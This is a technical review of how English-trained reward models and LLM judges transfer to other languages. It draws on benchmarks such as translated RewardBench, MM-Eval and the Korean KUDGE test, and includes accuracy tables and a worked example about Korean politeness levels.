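*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) shows that a shared space does not guarantee that two languages represent the same thing in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank trained small language models on arithmetic in two invented languages with no tokens in common. The arithmetic was modular, meaning numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock. When the models learned only addition, they stored the answers for both languages in almost the same set of directions, with an overlap of 0.94 out of 1. But within that shared space, the same number pointed in unrelated directions in the two languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015.

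Addition alone doesn't determine which number is which, because doubling every number keeps the sums correct. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 + 6 = 10. Also learning to pick the larger of two numbers removes this ambiguity, because doubling with wrap-around changes their order. With this second task, the cosine similarity rose to 0.84.

Riemenschneider and Frank then trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state in one language and tested it in the other, which is close to what an English-trained reward model does. The classifier predicted whether the answer to a sum was a particular number. When the language model had learned only addition, the classifier did no better than guessing, at 49%. When the model had learned both tasks, the classifier got about 77%. In models that learned addition and subtraction, the classifier reached 81% when the number was 0 but only 52% when the number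 was 1. Subtraction identifies zero, since any number minus itself is zero, but leaves the other numbers ambiguous.

If real languages behave similarly, scores could transfer for some qualities of an answer but not others within the same language pair. A correct calculation might score well in Korean for the same reason as in English, while an appropriate tone might not. Average accuracy would hide this difference. However, the models were tiny, and real multilingual text has many more clues to which words correspond, such as names, numerals and translated documents.

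In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found that a rotation was enough to match one model's hidden states to another's, even though each model had learned only a single language. After fitting the rotation on parallel sentences, they could find a sentence's translation among the test sentences 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible mappings did worse, at about 81%.

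The rotation also carried over facts. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's hidden state for one country, rotated it, and inserted it into another model as that model completed a sentence about a different country's capital. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Using the second model's own hidden states instead worked in 76% to 98% of cases.

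These models shared no training, so this is good evidence that much of the structure comes from the languages and the world they describe. The axes still matter, because an English reward model's weights would be useless on a separate Korean model until someone rotated the Korean model's states. A multilingual base model has one set of axes for all its languages, but that may not be enough, since Riemenschneider and Frank's addition-only models also had one set and their numbers still didn't line up.

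Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether making a model's internal states more similar across languages improves transfer between them. They started with XLM-R, an older multilingual model that encodes text but does not generate it. They trained versions of it to give more similar states to sentences and their translations, words and their translations, or both. They then trained each version on a task in English and tested it in nine other languages.

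The benefit of alignment depended on how much of the model the English training could change. On sorting sentences by topic, the original model scored 72% when the training updated only the final layer, and aligning whole sentences first added 10 to 15 points. When the training updated the whole model, the original scored 88%. No form of alignment raised that by more than a point or so, and some lowered it. Aligning only individual words lowered the score in both cases.

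Ordinary English training of the whole model did at least as well as alignment followed by training the last layer. Most reward models are trained the first way, so these results are a reason to expect a smaller gain from alignment than DIAL's 4 points. DIAL may have helped because it aligns the languages and learns the preferences at the same time, so later training can't undo the alignment. Veitsman and colleagues also found that closer hidden states did not reliably predict better transfer, which counts against using a similarity measure like Hong and colleagues' to judge how well a reward model will transfer.

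### Cues that look the same in every language

The content part of the equation includes everything that translations of an answer share, which means its meaning but also its length, bullet points and code blocks. A reward model that gave longer answers higher scores, regardless of meaning, would rank Korean answers about as well as English ones.

English reward models rely on cues such as length, as Wang and colleagues' English HelpSteer3 model did when the worse answer was longer. Wu and Choudhury showed in a toy task how easily a reward model learns the wrong rule. They trained models to pick the odd one out from lists of food, such as an apple among desserts, and then tested them on lists from other categories. Models trained in the ordinary way got 32% right on average, compared with 20% for guessing, while models trained with DIAL got 56%. The ordinary models had probably learned something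 like "not a dessert". A rule like that shows up as poor transfer, but reliance on length is harder to detect because length works as a cue in every language, which makes transfer look better than it is.

Cues such as length and layout can't fully explain why scores carry over. These cues mostly survive translation, so a reward model that used nothing else would do almost as well in Korean as in English. Hong and colleagues' English-trained Llama model was about 18 points less accurate in Korean than in English, which shows that much of its English accuracy depended on the meaning of the text. Some of the accuracy it kept in Korean could still come from cues.

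Length may also contribute to the offsets. Language models split text into tokens, and the same answer takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* attributes the higher scores of less common languages partly to the model's uncertainty, which it measures by adding up how surprising each token is. That total varies 2.6-fold across the 23 languages, while the average per token barely changes, so most of the variation must come from the number of tokens. A preference for longer answers could produce the same pattern. Within a single language, however, chat answers with a higher total mostly scored lower, the opposite of what a simple preference for length would produce.

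To separate the effects of understanding and length, researchers could give an English-trained reward model short good answers and long bad ones in Korean or Thai, as Wang and colleagues did in English. If its accuracy fell much further than it does in English, that would mean its scores depend more on length in those languages. Wu and colleagues used a simpler method in their reranking experiments, comparing their reward models with a length baseline.

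## How scoring weakens in languages with less text online

An English-trained reward model gets its ability in Hebrew or Swahili only from its base model's pretraining text, so it should be less accurate in languages that make up less of that text. Two benchmarks from 2024, both revised in 2025, measure this decline. Gureja and colleagues translated an English test into 23 languages, most of which have plenty of text online. Son and colleagues built MM-Eval, which includes a few languages with very little. Newer models are much more accurate, but researchers have tested few of them on the languages with the least text online.

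### Accuracy in 23 translated languages

The translated RewardBench covers 23 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Each language has 2,869 preference pairs: 1,430 on reasoning, 736 on safety, 407 in the hard chat set and 296 in ordinary chat. Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 models of three types: LLM judges, classifier reward models, and policies trained with DPO, which score a response by the log-ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model.

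On average, the judges scored 3% lower on the translated pairs than on the English originals, and the worst judge scored 6% lower. Classifier reward models and DPO policies both dropped by more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst.

The size of the loss depends on the kind of question. Gureja and colleagues found that the ten best models lost an average of about 6 points in each of ordinary chat, hard chat and safety, but only about 2 in reasoning, where code and equations look much the same in any language. The table lists the seven judges in that group separately from the other three models.

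| Change from English, in points | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, average of seven | −1.7 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −1.6 |
| URM, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B | −20.8 | −8.0 | −3.4 | −6.6 |
| BTRM, a classifier built on Qwen 2 7B | −10.3 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −4.7 |
| Tülu 2 13B, a DPO policy | −20.4 | −2.3 | −11.5 | +1.0 |

The judges lost almost no accuracy in ordinary chat, where the other three models lost 10 to 21 points. Some of that difference comes from the choice of models. The strongest judges were GPT-4 models and open models with up to 104 billion parameters, while the classifiers had between 7 and 13 billion. Some judges were much weaker, such as Gemma 1.1 7B, which got only 58% on the translated pairs. Models that weak have little accuracy to lose, so including them lowers the judges' average loss.

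The classifiers also varied much more from one language to the next. The table gives pairwise accuracy in five languages and on average.

| Model | Type | Spanish | Greek | Hebrew | Hindi | Persian | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 84.7 | 82.7 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| URM | Classifier | 79.8 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| BTRM | Classifier | 75.4 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 70.5 |
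| Tülu 2.5 13B | Classifier | 74.8 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 57.7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM judge | 66.0 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 63.8 |

URM's accuracy ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew. BTRM's accuracy was not especially low in Hebrew, but it was in Greek and Hindi, where it was at least 12 points below URM's. The amount of text online in each language is the same for both models, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves, for example from how their developers chose the pretraining text.

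The last row helps explain URM's result in Hebrew, because URM started from the same Llama model. URM beat the plain Llama judge by 13.8 points in both Spanish and Persian but only matched it in Hebrew. The Llama judge did as well in Hebrew as in its average language, so a general inability to read Hebrew is unlikely to explain URM's result. URM's reward training seems to have carried over to Persian but not to Hebrew. This evidence is only suggestive, because comparing two answers in words is a different task from scoring each one.

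### How closely accuracy follows resource level

Gureja and colleagues grouped the languages using Joshi and colleagues' classes and found that reward models tend to do better in languages with more data. Averaging their published scores within each class shows how much this tendency varies by model. These averages exclude Chinese because its two written forms fall into different classes.

| Model | Class 5 (4 languages) | Class 4 (11 languages) | Class 3 (6 languages) |
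|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.4 | 83.5 | 83.2 |
| URM | 77.8 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| BTRM | 73.4 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 71.5 | 66.9 | 63.9 |

From class 5 to class 3 languages, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell by about 1 point, URM's and BTRM's by about 4, and Tülu 2.5's by almost 8. Differences between languages in the same class were larger. Among the class 3 languages, URM scored 78.3% in Indonesian and 64.0% in Hebrew. Tülu 2.5 scored higher in Romanian (71.3%), a class 3 language, than in Hindi (56.3%), a class 4 language.

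Writing system explains some of the difference in accuracy between languages. Gureja and colleagues found the highest average accuracy in languages written in Latin and Cyrillic scripts. Tülu 2.5's accuracy was at least 69% in every European language written in those scripts and below 58% in Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian. Joshi's classes are also only a rough guide to the text a particular base model was trained on.

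The trend also covers a limited range of languages. Apart from traditional Chinese, none is below class 3. Hindi is the only South Asian language, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa. The results therefore show a decline from very well-resourced languages to moderately resourced ones, but provide no direct evidence about Swahili or Bengali.

### How much of the loss comes from translation

Gureja and colleagues translated the test with Google Translate, but *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* mistakenly describes it as professionally translated by people. The difference matters because translation software also tends to do worse in languages with less data, and its errors are then counted as the reward model's.

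Gureja and colleagues estimated the effect by translating the test again with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model they consider weaker than Google's. Models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version, which is a large share of the judges' average loss of 3% but a smaller share of the classifiers' loss.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found a much stronger effect. It tested judges that compare answers to questions about images, after translating the questions and answers with three Gemini models of different quality. The judge Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% accuracy across 25 languages with the best translator, compared with 64.4% and 58.1% with the two weaker ones. For a smaller judge, the variance across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2 with the weakest translator. The judges ranked in the same order throughout, so a translated test can still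 show which judge is better, but it is much less reliable for measuring how much accuracy a judge loses outside English.

Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers of three languages to choose between translated answers. The speakers initially agreed with the original English label on 84.1% of pairs in Hindi, 86.7% in Indonesian and 80.0% in Spanish. Most disagreements were about safety, where some annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. After the researchers filtered the items, discussed these cases with the annotators and corrected labels, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. A reward model that matched the Hindi speakers perfectly would therefore still score about 6 points below 100% on the Hindi pairs.

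### Different choices on the same pair

A reward model can be equally accurate in two languages but choose different answers. If it is right on 80% of pairs in both English and Korean, it might make the same mistakes in both. If it makes completely different mistakes, it will choose the same answer on only 60% of pairs.

Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

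$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the model makes the same choice in both languages, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If a model makes the same choice on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

No model was perfectly consistent across the 23 languages, and some varied much more than others. The most accurate models were not always the most consistent. For example, Gemma 2 9B had higher average accuracy (76.6%) than Llama 3 70B (71.8%), but Llama's choices changed less between languages. In Indonesian, the leading judges had weak or negative agreement with their English choices on many items.

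Most of the changes were in chat, with fewer in safety and reasoning items, which have more clearly correct answers. A developer who uses an English-trained reward model for open-ended chat should therefore expect more arbitrary choices than an average based mostly on mathematics and code would suggest.

### MM-Eval and the languages at the bottom of the scale

Son and colleagues avoided translating whole preference sets, because translation errors can make the original labels wrong. The main part of MM-Eval has 4,981 items in 18 languages, of which four are low-resource by Common Crawl share: Basque, Galician, Swahili and Telugu. It covers five areas:

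- **Reasoning:** mathematics questions with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by a Qwen model in the language of the question.
- **Chat:** answers that people wrote and ranked for OpenAssistant.
- **Linguistics:** questions about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike.
- **Language hallucination:** normal answers paired with copies that have words from other languages inserted.
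- **Safety:** a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini paired with a harmful answer translated by Google.

Averaged over 12 judges and reward models, accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8 points lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4 points lower on safety. The chat category includes no low-resource languages, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

Both figures are based on very few languages. Galician is the only low-resource language in the linguistics set, with 75 items. The safety set has three, with about 90 items each, and the reward models did worse in some than in others. GPT-4 is included for comparison.

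| Accuracy on safety | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3 | 86.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| URM | 78.3 | 77.5 | 43.0 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 33.3 | 37.6 |

The two reward models lost 5 points or less in Galician but 26 to 37 points in Basque and Swahili. Galician is close to Portuguese and Spanish, so a model that handles those languages can probably handle much of Galician too, whereas Basque has no living relatives. A language's share of the web doesn't capture this help from related languages, which may matter a lot to developers working with small languages that are closely related to large ones.

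URM chose the harmful answer more often than the refusal in both Basque and Swahili. GPT-4's accuracy was close to chance even in English. Several other models did far worse, choosing the harmful answer more often than the refusal in every language, so their scores are of little use for measuring the effect of language.

### Why the trend reverses on mathematics

On reasoning, the models did better in low-resource languages than in English. Skywork's reward model got 81.1% in Telugu, 77.7% in Swahili and 72.2% in English. Son and colleagues attribute this to the wrong solutions in their test items, which Qwen wrote. These are harder to tell from correct solutions in languages Qwen knows well than in Swahili.

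The way questions were selected may be another cause of the differences between languages. For each question, the team had Qwen write 32 solutions and kept the question only if at least one was correct and at least one was incorrect. This removed every question Qwen always got right. Of the 250 original questions per language, 222 remained in Telugu, 215 in Swahili and only 115 in English. The English set therefore consists mostly of questions Qwen found hard, while the Telugu set still includes many easy ones.

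A developer could see the same effect when a policy writes poorly in some language, because its good and bad answers may differ so plainly that even a weak reward model ranks them well. Ranking them would get harder as the policy improved.

### Good and bad answers move closer together

MM-Eval has a separate test in 122 languages, based on the human-translated reading test Belebele. The prompt asks for an example of a reading comprehension test in a given language. The good answer is a real Belebele item, with its passage, question and answer choices. The bad answer mixes parts of different items, so the question has nothing to do with the passage. Son and colleagues used 50 items per language and mixed the parts in the same way in every language.

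Anyone who can read the language should find it easy to tell the good answers from the bad ones. But GPT-4, Skywork's reward model and Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge, all gave good answers lower scores and bad answers higher ones in languages with less text online, narrowing the gap between them.

Son and colleagues summarise the change with the Language Consistency Index. The gap $g_i$ is the average score of the good answers in language $i$ minus the average score of the bad ones. The index is the average gap across all $N$ languages, divided by the largest gap, $g_{\max}$:

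$$\text{LCI} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_N}{N \times g_{\max}}$$

Suppose a judge's gaps in four languages are 4.0, 3.6, 2.0 and 1.0. Their average is 2.65, and dividing that by the largest gap, 4.0, gives 0.66. A judge with the same gap in every language would get 1.

The proprietary judges scored close to 0.8 or above. Open judges and reward models struggled to exceed 0.6, which is worse than the example.

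The index ignores how large the gaps are, so a model with a gap of only 0.1 in every language would also get 1. A single unusual language can also change the result substantially. Adding a fifth language with a gap of 8.0 to the example would lower the index from 0.66 to 0.47, with the other four unchanged. Reward models are more exposed to this because their scores have no upper limit, while a judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 can never have a gap above 4. Unlimited scores can't fully explain the low results, though, because open judges with fixed scales also did badly.

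The judge model Prometheus 2 gave a good answer about when human ancestors began to walk on two legs 5 out of 5 in English but 1 out of 5 in Malayalam. Its explanation for the Malayalam score criticised a question about a device's battery life, which was not in the text. In Amharic, it gave 5 out of 5 to a jumbled item about courier companies and praised a passage on library services that the item did not contain. A better scoring rubric would not have helped in either case, because the judge was commenting on text that did not exist.

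A classifier reward model doesn't explain its scores, so the same failure would show up only as a middling score. Narrower gaps between scores also make it easier for language-specific errors to change the model's ranking.

### Average scores rise as text becomes scarcer

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* compared 23 languages and found that the average score from four reward models was higher for languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

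This seems to conflict with MM-Eval, where good answers got lower scores in low-resource languages. Both results can hold if scores for bad answers rise more than scores for good answers fall. MM-Eval also tests some languages with far less text than any of the 23 in the other study.

When a single cut-off was set for all languages so that half of all answers passed, the share passing differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. On safety items, one Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but it let through 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A developer who checked only pairwise accuracy would have seen a drop of just 6 points.

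Separate cut-offs for each language would fix this only if the system always identified the language correctly. In a small test, the study put Hindi content inside English text. A standard language detector labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English, so the system applied the lower English cut-off to them. The share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

### Reward models and judges since 2025

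Newer models are more accurate on the translated pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the English-trained reward model that Zhang and colleagues used to build preference pairs, averaged 88.2% accuracy across the 23 languages, 12 points above URM, a classifier of similar size.

Zhang and colleagues also give its accuracy in six languages: 91.3% in Dutch, 91.0% in Italian, 90.9% in Spanish, 90.6% in Portuguese, and 90.2% in both French and German. All six are western European languages with plenty of text online. Based on these figures and the overall average, its accuracy in the remaining languages averages about 87.3%. The table repeats this calculation for three other models.

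| Model | Type | Six western European languages | All other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | Classifier | 78.6 | 75.3 | 3.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 90.7 | 87.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 84.6 | 83.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | LLM judge | 91.2 | 90.6 | 0.6 |

The newer classifier is about 12 points better than URM in both groups of languages, but the gap between the groups is the same size. Among judges, the gap fell from 1.5 points to 0.6. Two models of each type are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that better base models and more preference data can raise a classifier's accuracy in both groups without narrowing the gap. The classifiers' gap has widened in relative terms, since the newer one's error rate of 12.7% in one group is over a third higher than its 9.3% in the other.

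Zhang and colleagues publish no English accuracy for the Skywork model, so how much accuracy it loses outside English is unknown. Anugraha and colleagues tested newer LLM judges on both English and translated pairs. Qwen3-8B, used as a judge without extra training, got 88.8% on the English pairs and 86.6% on the translated ones, a loss of about 2 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost 3.5 points. Judges in 2024 lost about as much but were much less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as Qwen3-8B, averaged only 63.8% on the translated pairs.

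These improvements were measured on a test without low-resource languages. Anugraha and colleagues did include some low-resource languages that were missing from their judges' training data, but in a study where 20 people rated the judges' written reasoning. The raters often preferred it to other models' reasoning, which is encouraging, but a well-written explanation can still support the wrong choice, as the Amharic example shows.

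### Judges that compare answers about images

Laskar and colleagues extended the question to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Because none of the 23 languages was low-resource, they added Bengali and Kazakh. Their main test gives a judge an image, a question about it and two answers, and asks it to pick the better answer. The images are the same in every language, so one might expect them to help where the text is hard to understand.

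They tested 22 judges in 25 languages, including English. Most were least accurate in Kazakh.

| Judge | English | Bengali | Kazakh | All 25 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.6 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.6 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 68.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 57.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 |

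GPT-5 lost only 1 point between English and Kazakh, so the test is not unusually hard in Kazakh for a strong enough judge. The open models lost 8 to 9 points, and InternVL scored close to chance. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly as accurate in most of the other languages as in English, so a test without Kazakh would have shown almost no drop in its accuracy.

LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained in English specifically to judge answers about images, scored about 50% both in English and on average across languages. Because it had no useful accuracy in English, its results don't show how well English preference training carries over to other languages.

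Judges were also more influenced by answer order, an irrelevant cue, in languages other than English. Laskar and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how much accuracy changed. The average change was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages for the InternVL family, 5.1 and 10.0 for Gemma 3, and 11.0 and 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. A classifier reward model scores one answer at a time, so order can't affect it, but length or layout could similarly influence its scores more outside English.

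### Testing one language at a time

Published averages are often a poor guide to how well an LLM judge scores text in a particular language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how researchers have checked their LLM judges. Some reported agreement with human experts only for several languages combined, and one relied on a figure for GPT-4 from an English test. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which draws on 1.07 million scores, concludes that developers need to validate both the judge and the way they prompt it in each language before using them.

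Such a check needs more data than most of these tests provide. With 90 pairs, about the number per language in MM-Eval's safety set, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 pairs. For Basque or Swahili, a developer would probably have to collect most of those pairs from speakers of the language.

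## What English-trained reward models miss in other languages

Most of the accuracy figures in the earlier sections come from pairs in which one answer is more correct, safer or more helpful than the other. These general qualities matter in any language, and English-trained reward models often rank answers well by them. There is much less evidence about how well the models judge language-specific qualities. In Korean, these include natural phrasing, correct grammar, the right level of politeness and facts that hold in Korea. The models give lower scores to badly damaged text, such as a sentence with foreign words dropped into it, but nobody has shown that they do the same for an answer that is merely awkward or impolite.

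### Good and bad results on one Korean test

English-trained reward models show both a clear success and a clear failure on KUDGE, a Korean test set. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, wrote 90 prompts by hand on Korean subjects such as history, food and social issues, and collected answers from 31 language models. Fifteen native Korean speakers rated the answers from 1 to 5, with two people rating each answer, and the team dropped answers whose two ratings were more than a point apart. They then paired answers that scored above 3 with answers that scored 2 or less, which gave 818 preference pairs. This rule leaves out close calls, so the pairs mostly test whether a scorer can tell a decent answer from a poor one.

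The team also made a second test from answers that people had rated above 4. An annotator inserted a false statement into each answer, and three reviewers checked the altered answers. The team kept the 54 in which all three found the error and paired each with its original. The table gives pairwise accuracy on both tests and on RewardBench, the English test set.

| Scorer | Type | RewardBench (English) | 818 Korean pairs | 54 pairs with a falsified answer |
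|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-RM-8B | Classifier reward model | 84.4 | 90.2 | 38.9 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Classifier reward model | 89.4 | 89.1 | 42.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Classifier reward model | 92.5 | 88.1 | Not tested |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Classifier reward model | 93.8 | 81.1 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 85.2 | 89.1 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 87.3 | 87.8 | 66.7 |

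On the 818 pairs, the four English-trained reward models did about as well as the best LLM judges, and FsfairX beat all 20 judges. The reward models' ranking in Korean is the exact reverse of their ranking in English. Son and colleagues suspect that the models with larger English training sets fit English, or RewardBench itself, too closely. Four models are too few to establish this, especially since OffsetBias is partly a copy of FsfairX.

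To find out what makes a good judge of Korean answers, the team compared the 20 LLM judges. Their RewardBench scores accounted for 81% of the variation in their accuracy on the Korean pairs, while their scores on KMMLU, a test of knowledge in Korean, accounted for 65%. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so the team then removed the part of each score that a model's size would predict:

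$$X_{\text{RB}|S} = X_{\text{RB}} - \beta_S X_S$$

Here $X_{\text{RB}}$ is the RewardBench score, $X_S$ is the model's size, and $\beta_S$ comes from regressing the score on size. The team also removed the effect of size from a combined score on four Korean benchmarks, then used the two remainders together to predict accuracy on KUDGE. For the preference pairs, the coefficient was 0.26 for English judging skill and 0.02 for Korean ability, and only the first was statistically significant.

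This suggests that judging is largely a general skill that carries over from English to Korean. EXAONE 3.0, which LG pretrained on both English and Korean text, fits the pattern. It scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on Korean knowledge (44.9% to 41.6%), but the two did about equally well on the Korean pairs (81.9% and 82.1%).

However, the regression is weaker evidence than it looks. The reported R² of 0.52 and F statistic of 2.72 fit a regression on about eight models, not 20, and with so few models the overall result is not statistically significant. The pairs also have wide gaps in quality, so a judge could get most of them right without knowing much about Korea.

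### False facts and foreign words

When choosing between an original answer and a falsified one, FsfairX picked the original in 21 of 54 pairs (39%) and OffsetBias in 23 (43%), while guessing would average 50%. With so few pairs, neither result is clearly worse than guessing, but both are far below the roughly 90% that the same models reached on the main test.

Of the 54 falsifications, 34 changed only a word or so. One moved the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. A longer one swapped the descriptions of two Korean poets, and another described Korean gardens as symmetrical and French baroque gardens as imitating nature's irregularity. A Korean reader can easily spot such errors, but the text reads as smoothly as before.

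Son and colleagues treat this as a limit on how well English-trained reward models carry over to Korean. But they did not falsify English answers in the same way, so they could not tell whether the models would have done better in English. Another of their tests suggests the models would not have. It used 99 graduate-level science questions in both Korean and English, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The four reward models chose the correct solution only 9% to 19% of the time in Korean and 10% to 34% in English. They are therefore poor at checking difficult claims in either language, which probably explains much of their failure on Korean facts too.

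The LLM judges did better on the falsified pairs, but partly by luck. Claude chose the original 37 times and identified the real error 32 times, while GPT-4o chose it 36 times and identified the error 26 times. Claude gave made-up reasons in 16 cases and GPT-4o in 13. When shown only the falsified answer, each judge found the error in 9 of the 54 cases. A classifier reward model scores answers one at a time, so it never sees the two versions side by side.

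The team analysed unwanted foreign words separately, for LLM judges but not for reward models. In a sample of the rated answers, they found 149 with non-Korean words or characters, including one about South Korea's low birth rate that switched between English and Korean every few words. For GPT-4o, Claude and most of the other judges, the gap between their scores and people's scores followed a different pattern on these answers than on the full set. The team concluded that judges do not penalise unwanted language as people do.

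English words in an answer may raise its score. Prometheus 2, whose training data were mostly English, rated Korean answers much more accurately than the model it started from. But the answers that only the starting model rated correctly contained more English text (766 characters on average) than those that only Prometheus 2 rated correctly (673). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* describes a stronger case, a multilingual benchmark whose judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. The developers rewrote the judging prompt to prevent this, but a classifier reward model has no such prompt.

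### What a score can learn from English pairs

A reward model can only learn from the ways in which the two answers in its training pairs differ. The Bradley-Terry loss shows this directly. For a pair with hidden states $h_c$ (chosen) and $h_r$ (rejected), the gradient of the loss with respect to the scoring weights $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = -(1 - p)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the chosen answer. Each training step moves the weights along the difference between the two hidden states. English answers often differ in correctness, detail or willingness to help, so the weights come to depend on the directions that represent these qualities.

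Korean verb endings show how polite the speaker is being. The *hapsyo* level is formal, *haeyo* is the polite level of everyday conversation, and *hae* is for friends and children. The base model may represent these levels along some direction $u$. If English answers never differ along $u$, then $u \cdot (h_c - h_r)$ is zero for every training pair, and the reward head's weight in that direction stays where it started, usually close to zero. The score then barely depends on politeness level, even though the hidden state encodes it.

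English-trained reward models can also miss errors in grammar that English lacks. Turkish suffixes change their vowel to match the word they attach to, so "at nine" is *dokuzda*, and *dokuzde* is a mistake. The English answer pairs used for training can't include examples of this kind of mistake.

Suppose a customer asks a Korean bank's assistant when the branch opens. Answer A is "은행은 오전 9시에 문을 엽니다" and answer B is "은행은 오전 9시에 문을 열어". Both mean "The bank opens at 9 a.m.", but A is formal and B uses the casual level for close friends, which is rude coming from a bank. Answer C is as casual as B but adds the Saturday hours, which the customer didn't ask for. The table shows their scores under invented weights.

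| | Correctness | Suitable politeness | Extra detail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.3 | |
| Answer A (formal) | 2.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Answer B (casual) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Answer C (casual, with Saturday hours) | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.15 |

The reward model gives A a 50.5% chance of beating B, barely better than a coin toss. It ranks C above A because a little extra detail outweighs the difference in politeness. Most Korean customers would probably choose A over both.

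In practice, training usually updates the base model too. English also has formal and casual styles, and a multilingual base model may represent these partly along the same directions as Korean politeness levels. Some of what the reward model learned about English style would then carry over to Korean, though not necessarily correctly. If the English labellers liked a friendly, casual tone, the reward model might score casual Korean higher in settings where it is rude.

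Some English preference pairs include badly written answers, often from weak models. A reward model can learn from them that garbled text is bad, which should help in any language where the base model can recognise such text. If so, English-trained reward models will penalise obviously broken text in other languages but miss errors in text that still looks fluent.

Hong and colleagues' English-trained models did worse on Chinese chat than their Chinese-trained ones. This result does not clearly support the argument, because all their Chinese pairs were translations and the labels therefore did not reflect any Chinese speaker's view of natural Chinese.

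### Rhymes, inserted words and translations

Reward models scored well above chance on two parts of MM-Eval, a multilingual benchmark with the same first author as KUDGE. These results seem at first to contradict the argument.

| Scorer | Linguistics | Language hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| URM | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| FsfairX | 79.1 | 87.8 |
| OffsetBias | 80.7 | 84.2 |
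| Tülu 2.5 13B | 75.1 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 (LLM judge) | 91.7 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 87.1 | 69.2 |

The linguistics part has 450 items, such as questions about rhymes, in six languages, including English. Annotators took most of the words from beginners' vocabulary. A reward model needs some knowledge of the language to do well, but it scores whether a factual answer is right. It could get every rhyme question right and still give no weight to whether an answer reads naturally.

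The language hallucination part is closer to a test of fluency. It has 1,203 pairs in seven languages, and GPT-4o inserted foreign words into the worse answer in each pair. All five reward models did better than GPT-4o on these pairs, and three also did better than GPT-4. This rules out the strongest version of the argument, that English-trained reward models cannot detect any errors that are only in the language of an answer.

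The inserted-word test and KUDGE's false-fact test both pair an answer with a damaged copy of itself. FsfairX chose the undamaged answer 87.8% of the time when the damage was a foreign word and 38.9% of the time when it was a false statement. OffsetBias chose it 84.2% and 42.6% of the time, respectively. A stray foreign word makes the text look odd, whereas the year 1110 in place of 1910 does not. The two tests use different languages and topics, but the gap is what one would expect from models that penalise visibly broken text and little else.

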